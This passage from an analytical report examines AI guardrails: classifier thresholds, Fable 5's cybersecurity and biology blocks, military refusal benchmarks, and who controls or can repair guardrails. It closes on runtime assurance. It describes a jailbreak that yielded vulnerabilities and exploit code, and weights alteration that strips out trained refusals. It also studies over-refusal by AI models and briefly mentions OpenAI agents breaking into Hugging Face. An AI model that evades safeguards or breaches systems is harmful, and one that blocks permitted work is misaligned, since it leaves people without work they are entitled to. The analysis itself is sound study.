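If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.9% likely to be innocent.

The developer also has to consider how many extra catches and false alarms each further change of the threshold adds. In the example, the guard blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Suppose that with a lower threshold it would catch 98% of harmful exchanges and block 0.5% of harmless ones. It would then catch three more harmful exchanges and block 45,000 more harmless ones, or 15,000 for each extra catch. Someone who accepts 53 false alarms per catch could reasonably reject 15,000.

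These totals also don't show which users are mistakenly blocked. If people who work in computer security account for 1% of the 10 million exchanges and all 5,000 mistaken blocks, they lose 5% of their exchanges. In a session of ten exchanges, one of these users would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming the blocks are spread randomly across the group's exchanges.

### How Anthropic set the margin for Fable 5

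When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the safety margin for computer security much wider than at any earlier launch. A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve because, as Anthropic explains, an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. The invented drone's rule has a margin too. It forbids strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, although most strikes at 450 metres would leave the hospital unharmed.

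Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use. Penetration testing, in the second row, means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing programs that exploit a security hole | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
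| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding holes that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known holes, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

When a company's own tester asks for help with a penetration test, the work is legitimate, but blocking the request follows Anthropic's policy. Anthropic acknowledges that such tasks are part of security professionals' daily work, and that only the person's identity and authority distinguish them from an attack. A false positive rate that counts only blocks that depart from the policy would therefore omit much of the legitimate work that the guard stops.

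The line between the middle two categories also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block searches for security holes that only Fable 5 could find, but sees little reason to block a search that many available models could do as well. The same request can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model.

Repairing one weakness can increase false alarms elsewhere. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards, and the model went offline for more than two weeks during the dispute that followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

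### Defenders' complaints

Security professionals began complaining within a day of the launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security group, who said the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically passed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker Opus 4.8.

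Anthropic's scheme classes incident response as benign, so the blocks that Lee described look like real mistakes. But these reports are a few experts' first impressions. Across all users, the switch to a weaker model occurred in under 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure reported by The Hacker News (2026). That figure includes correct blocks, so mistaken blocks must have affected a smaller share of sessions. It also includes users who never mention security, so it is a poor guide to how often the guard interrupts someone like Lee.

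A user whose request goes to a weaker model still gets an answer but loses the difference between the two models. For security work, this can be the whole benefit of the newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the classifiers fired consistently on every test of cyber capability. The company therefore considers the guarded model nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

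A refusal during an emergency also causes delays. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco Talos, describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused the forensic work. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response. An investigator has to examine the attacker's code, so a request from the victim can look much like a request from the attacker.

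Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks considerably. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If the two figures are comparable, which is uncertain, about a sixth of the original blocks remain:

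$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. If so, Anthropic did not simply raise the threshold, because that would have let more attacks through. But part of the first reduction came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security holes, while its classifiers still block such searches in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software. Attackers more often have only the compiled form. A fall in blocks can therefore reflect both better classifiers and a more permissive policy.

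In Anthropic's comparison of its models, the safeguards on the less capable Sonnet 5 block less defensive coding than those on Fable 5.1, but they also miss some of the searches in compiled programs that Anthropic wants to stop.

### Questions that soldiers ask

Civilian guardrails cause more problems for military users, because violence is part of their ordinary work. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse to help these users. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models to the military. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI assistance, aiming for realistic, common ones that a model might classify as unsafe.

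The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own. The table gives results for some of these models. Its columns leave out evasive or blank replies and cases where the model didn't know enough to answer.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
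| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions of any public model and GPT 5 Nano the fewest, though Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate. The veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so a soldier would see different rates in a normal day's work. On 1,500 variants that language models generated from the veterans' questions, GPT 5.2 answered 15.9% and DeepSeek R1 86.7%. The models ranked in much the same order as on the original questions, so the benchmark is better evidence of which models refuse more than of how often any of them refuses in practice. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

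The researchers treat every refusal as a failure because a soldier could have a legitimate reason to ask each question. A public chat assistant usually can't tell whether the person asking is a soldier, and a terrorist might want the same answer. Some of the refusals may therefore be appropriate for a public service even though they would be wrong for an army. The benchmark also records only whether a model answered, so a model could score well while giving wrong answers.

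Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no response to 12.8% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues think that separate guardrails around the model probably caused this. They note that a military deployment could remove such guardrails much more easily than it could change refusals trained into the model.

Trained refusals can persist through further training. EdgeRunner built one of its models by training an open-weight OpenAI model further for military tasks, but it still answered only 3.0% of the questions. After the researchers altered its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, it answered 69.5%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. The average loss on general tests was also about 2%, but the model did 13% worse on one that measures whether it repeats popular misconceptions.

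Removing the remaining refusals hurt performance much more. A version that answered 93% of the questions performed about 14% worse on military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model needs its own training from an early stage, without the examples that teach civilian models to refuse. EdgeRunner would profit if armies agreed, but the measured losses support the narrower claim that altering a finished model has limits. Another EdgeRunner product, built on a French company's model, answered 63.7% of the questions without such alteration. An army may therefore gain nearly as much by starting from a model that refuses less.

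### Do civilian models know the military's rules?

A model might refuse soldiers' questions because its civilian training conflicts with military law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from three US sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them.

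One question is about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model that applied an everyday moral rule might wrongly answer that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful.

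The models mostly knew such rules. Their average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Only six models refused any question, and the one that refused most did so nine times, or 1.7% of the time. Together the six refused 33 times in nearly 11,000 attempts.

Several models took both tests, and how often a model refused in one was a poor guide to how often it refused in the other. GPT-5 Mini refused none of the ARMOR questions and got 94.3% right, but it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused the second-most ARMOR questions, but it was the public model most willing to answer the veterans.

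Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent wording by hand so that a model would not refuse because of a single word, while EdgeRunner's veterans looked for subjects that provoke refusal. To answer a quiz, the model also only has to recognise a rule, whereas a soldier asking for help with an operation wants something that could cause harm. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests even when military law permits them.

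Civilian safety training therefore seems compatible with knowing military rules, but it does not make a model's refusals follow those rules. ARMOR can't show whether a model would refuse an unlawful order, because every question has a correct option and the researchers count any refusal as an error. Johns and colleagues suggest that models with high civilian safety scores can be less useful to the military, but they did not compare civilian safety scores with military ones. Their evidence is a handful of refusals, including some that words like "engage" seemed to trigger.

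In this test, wrong answers were a much larger problem than refusals. Even the best models were wrong nearly 5% of the time, and the weakest almost 19%. The models were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing military advantage against harm to civilians. A soldier notices a refusal and can look elsewhere, but may act on a confident mistake about the law. Most of the models were small or old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

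### Do operators remove guards that block too much?

Some critics argue that strict guardrails defeat their own purpose because frustrated operators remove them or switch to models without them. This has happened in a few cases. EdgeRunner altered a model's weights because of its refusals, and Hugging Face switched models partway through an investigation. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a backup model that will do the work.

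These cases show that over-blocking can have this effect, but not how often it does. Operators also choose open-weight models to save money or to keep data on their own machines. A user who is annoyed by the blocks but keeps using the model is unlikely to make the news. A better test would compare customers who are often blocked by mistake with similar customers who rarely are, and count how many in each group leave.

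Switching quickly also takes skill. Hugging Face could do it because it hosts open-weight models as a business, but Bianco points out that most organisations could not. Armies that run models on their own hardware can leave out any classifier that is not part of the model. The critics' claim is therefore most plausible for operators that have technical staff and control the model, a description that fits many military users better than an ordinary company.

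### The case for accepting the cost

Anthropic went furthest with biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked even though it knew that most of the people affected would be students, patients and scientists. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

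Anthropic also argues that harmful and useful biology are often hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier that allowed all such work would also help someone who wanted the poison.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The change helped most with ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so false alarms continued to affect professional drug researchers.

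This argument is strongest when a missed request could lead to mass deaths and a mistaken block only gives the user a slightly weaker model. It is weaker if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Bianco argues that they can in computer security, where open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. The argument also depends on the guard stopping attackers. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that Fable 5's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", unlikely to stop attackers with time and resources.

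The harm from a mistaken block also depends on the user. A student can wait or accept a weaker answer, but a defender in the middle of a break-in or a soldier under fire may lose far more, so no single threshold suits all of them. Anthropic has responded by offering Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, to vetted security and biology professionals.

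## Who repairs the guardrail, and who can switch it off?

A company that runs a guardrail on its own servers can retrain a classifier within days, and every user gets the repair at once. The same control lets the company withdraw the model from everyone, and lets a government order it to. Both happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 within three weeks of its release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Anthropic's models, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding.

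On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee in its US offices. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

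The government cited national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and bypass the guardrails against malicious use. The Commerce Department's letter also relied on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

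According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic replied the same day that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

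Those tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what others could have obtained with the same technique. More work can also make a jailbreak more capable. SiliconANGLE quotes a tester, apparently from the UK AI Security Institute, whose team spent two more days extending a jailbreak until it sometimes allowed several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic nevertheless classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

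Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so we can't infer from it how well the classifier handles variations. The repair may also have done more to end the dispute than to improve security. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. If they were right about the earlier version, the government had shut down a well-guarded model, and the repair gave users more false alarms for only a small improvement in security.

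The legal basis for the order may matter longer than the order itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The letter to Anthropic treated remote use of a model as an export. If the courts accept that, the government can restrict almost any American model that foreigners use over the internet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

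### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. After the withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, on which it is working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | A low score | A high score |
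|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
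| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software.

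A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, which drafted it shortly after arguing that the bypass was harmless for the same reason. The principle is still sensible, but the rating depends heavily on who chooses the comparison models and how hard the assessors try to get more out of the jailbreak. An outside assessor would be more credible than the developer on both points.

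The scale also does not specify what a government should do at each level. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but a government would not have to wait for those countermeasures, even if it used the same rating.

### Copies that the developer cannot repair

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for everyone because its users had access to the model but no copy of it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, run them without a separate classifier and keep them indefinitely. The developer can publish a better version but cannot change existing copies. *Security Stress Test* points out that a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

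Control over a guardrail helps only if the developer uses it to make repairs. FAR.AI ran the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own online service, and the attack took about 15 minutes. DeepSeek could have put a classifier in front of the model or blocked that particular prompt, but apparently did neither.

Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 with one letter because one company controlled access to it. An army has a reason to prefer open weights, because no supplier or foreign government can take the model away during a war, but it then has to find and repair the weaknesses itself.

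Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security agencies, falls between these cases. Its weights are not public. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

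Anthropic's ban on using Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare therefore existed only in the contract. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Repairs are slower than for Fable 5 and need the customer's consent.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI kept more control. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It described the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The document lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

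The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs the guardrails and updates the classifiers itself, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers are involved in the work. The company argues that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines, whereas other developers have relied mainly on usage policies. If the government broke the contract, OpenAI could end it.

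The published clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government could not escape the limit by relaxing them later. That does not cover situations where today's rules don't require human control.

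A classifier on cloud traffic can check some uses quite well. Suppose a drone's software sent the model a camera image every two seconds and asked which object to strike. The classifier could flag this from the images, the wording and the regular timing of the requests, and OpenAI could cut the connection.

It can verify much less about what happens to an answer afterwards. Suppose an analyst asks the model to rank 40 enemy vehicles by military importance. The ranking might go into a commander's briefing or directly into software that assigns drones to targets, and the request could be identical in both cases. The model might also write code for that software, or label thousands of images to train a small image recogniser that will run on a drone. Each request could look like ordinary analysis or programming. A classifier that blocked all such work would also block much of what the Pentagon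 is paying for.

The classifier can't confirm that a person made the final decision, either. A request may state that an officer will review every target, but that is no better evidence than a stranger's claim to be in a bug bounty. OpenAI's cleared staff could find out more by asking how a unit uses the answers. Their access probably matters more than the classifiers for overseeing later use, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify what they may inspect.

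### Why edge deployment would end the arrangement

OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this contract, because such weapons would need edge deployment, with the model running on the device. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* bases the argument on such a weapon having to make its own decisions in real time. A drone that relied on a distant data centre would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio link.

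If OpenAI allowed its model to run on the drone, requests would no longer pass through OpenAI's servers. The company could install a classifier alongside the model, but it would not learn what the classifier had flagged, and any repair would have to wait until someone updated the drone. Cancelling the contract would not stop any copies of the model from running. The Pentagon could also remove the classifier. That would leave only the refusal training, which anyone with the weights can weaken, as EdgeRunner did with an OpenAI model.

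| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who can repair the guardrail | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own decision or a government's order |
| OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's cloud | OpenAI and the Pentagon | OpenAI | OpenAI or the Pentagon |
| Claude Gov | The Pentagon | Anthropic, by supplying a new model that the Pentagon accepts | The Pentagon |
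| A copy on a device in the field | Whoever controls the device | Whoever controls the device | Whoever controls the device |

The cloud condition is thus a real barrier to weapons that need the language model's answers during combat, but a much weaker one to weapons that someone has designed or programmed with the model's help. Anthropic seems to have thought little of the condition. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a report in The Atlantic, the company turned down a similar cloud provision, and a source said the decision "didn't take much analysis".

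### "Minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's control over its guardrails also depends on what kind of model it agrees to supply. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

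OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they ever agreed to this wording. OpenAI says it comes from an early Pentagon draft that the company rejected, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

That may well be true, but the government's handling of the document makes it hard to check. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the version with that number the same day. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

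Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The phrase could also have a more innocent meaning, since public models refuse a large share of soldiers' questions and an army has good reason to want one that refuses less. OpenAI could supply such a model and still enforce its red lines with separate classifiers. But enforcement would then depend almost entirely on those classifiers, and the arrangement would be even less suitable for a device that OpenAI can't reach.

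### Should a company or the state hold the switch?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to deal with sabotage.

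The Pentagon issued the designations under two different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August the district court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a panel of D.C. Circuit appeals judges upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. MeriTalk reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic cannot take Pentagon contracts but can work with other government agencies.

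The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March a senior official, Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted that claim and covered only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. The district court found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and noted that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update.

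The appeals judges gave the Pentagon's fear more weight. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

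Testing can reduce this risk but not remove it, because a deliberate fault could be designed to appear only in a situation that no tester thought of. This is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Since deployed copies of Claude Gov do not change, the Pentagon could also keep using a version it trusts while it examines the next one, though it would fall behind by doing so.

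The case for state control rests on accountability and reliability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Commanders also have to know that a system will work when they need it. Michael described a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had supposedly said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to a red line. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But an army that had to phone a supplier during a battle would have a strong objection. Khlaaf, who is critical of the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals, also worries about companies making decisions about warfare that states have a duty to make.

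Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The argument on surveillance was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so "all lawful uses" permits too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic now also argues that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

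Neither side's principle fully explains what happened. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but Anthropic had no technical means of stopping them. OpenAI, which runs live guardrails on the Pentagon's traffic, has far more power to stop them, yet the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, so its guardrails would enforce only limits that both sides had agreed on. On that view, the dispute was mainly over who sets the limits rather than who has the technical means to enforce them.

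Explicit limits make it easier to combine the supplier's knowledge with the state's authority. On the invented drone, the recogniser's maker could state the conditions in which it had tested the recogniser, and the army could write those conditions into the wrapper's rule. The army could then change the rule without the maker's help, and no outside company could stop a strike. But a commander who can edit the rule can also delete the condition that protects hospitals, so the wrapper restrains that commander only if someone else has to approve the change.

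## Are fixed rules on actions more dependable than filters on content?

Fixed rules on actions are more dependable than filters on content when people can define what they forbid in quantities that a machine can measure reliably. Jailbreaks succeed partly because a classifier has to judge what a text means, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A short program can check a rule such as "stay at least 30 metres from the other aircraft" by arithmetic, without judging meaning. Engineers can sometimes prove that the rule will hold whatever the learned component proposes.

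Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. It is older than today's language models, and one version has been saving fighter pilots since 2014.

### Using a component that nobody can verify

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains it with two programs that sort a list. The developer has proved the slow program correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. The developer can still use the fast program by adding a small verified checker that lets the program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list.

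The combined system always sorts correctly, even if a saboteur wrote the fast program, as long as that program cannot tamper with the checker.

Flying is harder to check than sorting, because a computer often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha therefore checks only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that a simpler controller could still handle. The system rejects any command that might fail this test and accepts all others, even poor ones. This design is called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

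Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs complex software written for that aircraft. Its second controller uses methods developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older methods can handle.

### One decision, step by step

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how such a system makes a decision:

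1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to. The state is a set of numbers, such as position and speed.
3. The monitor checks whether that state belongs to the safe set.
4. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. If it doesn't, a backup controller takes over.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. Let $C_A$ be the states that break no rule at present, and $C_S$ the safe set, from which the backup can keep the system within the rules. Engineers have to show that

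$$C_S \subseteq C_A \quad \text{and} \quad x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \;\text{ for all } t \ge t_0$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$. A system that starts in the safe set must never leave it, a property called invariance.

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so it is in the safe set if

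$$d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

The left side is the car's spare distance. Suppose $a$ is 5 and the monitor checks a new command every tenth of a second. The car starts 45 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the learned driver keeps proposing to accelerate by 3 metres per second every second.

| | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
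| Start | 45.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 5.0 m |
| After the first proposal | 43.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 41.2 m | 1.8 m |
| Predicted after the second | 40.9 m | 20.6 m/s | 42.4 m | −1.5 m |

The monitor accepts the first proposal and rejects the second. The backup then brakes fully, and the car stops 1.8 metres from the wall. The spare distance stays the same during full braking, because each metre the car travels takes one metre off both the distance to the wall and the distance it needs to stop. This completes the proof, because at every step the car either moves to a state that the monitor has checked to be safe or brakes, and braking keeps a safe state safe.

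Full braking is abrupt. A gentler method is to use the safe command closest to the one proposed. In the example, slowing by about 0.6 metres per second every second would have been enough for the next tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this method gives smoother control but generally needs more computation.

The calculation does not depend on how the learned driver works, so the proof covers every command the driver could propose, even if someone has deliberately corrupted the driver. A jailbreak test, by contrast, covers only the attacks the testers tried. The proof also remains valid when the developer retrains the driver.

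Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the whole job, because a monitor and a backup add parts that can fail or be attacked.

### Calculating the safe set by software

The car's safe set fits into one formula. When the rules are more complicated, software can calculate which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Before the learning starts, software builds a monitor, called a shield, from the safety rule and a rough model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. The shield permits only actions after which the learner can still avoid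 breaking the rule, even if the environment makes the worst of those moves.

One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in each second and up to one litre flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could then bring the level to 100. The software derived the 93-litre limit from the rule and the model of the tank.

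The researchers proved that a shielded learner can break the rule only if the model of the environment is wrong. They also proved that the shield interferes no more than necessary. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the learner could not reliably avoid a violation after taking that action.

In a simulation, a shielded car learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the test. The shielded car also learned faster. But the simulator gave the shield the car's exact position, which a real car would have to measure. Alshiekh and colleagues say their method's main drawback is that it needs a model of what is unsafe, a need they consider unavoidable.

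### The system that pulls up for the pilot

In the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the human pilot is the component that nobody can verify. Tight turns in a fighter can make a pilot pass out, and a busy pilot may not notice that the aircraft is diving. According to Air Combat Command, the software predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, then compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

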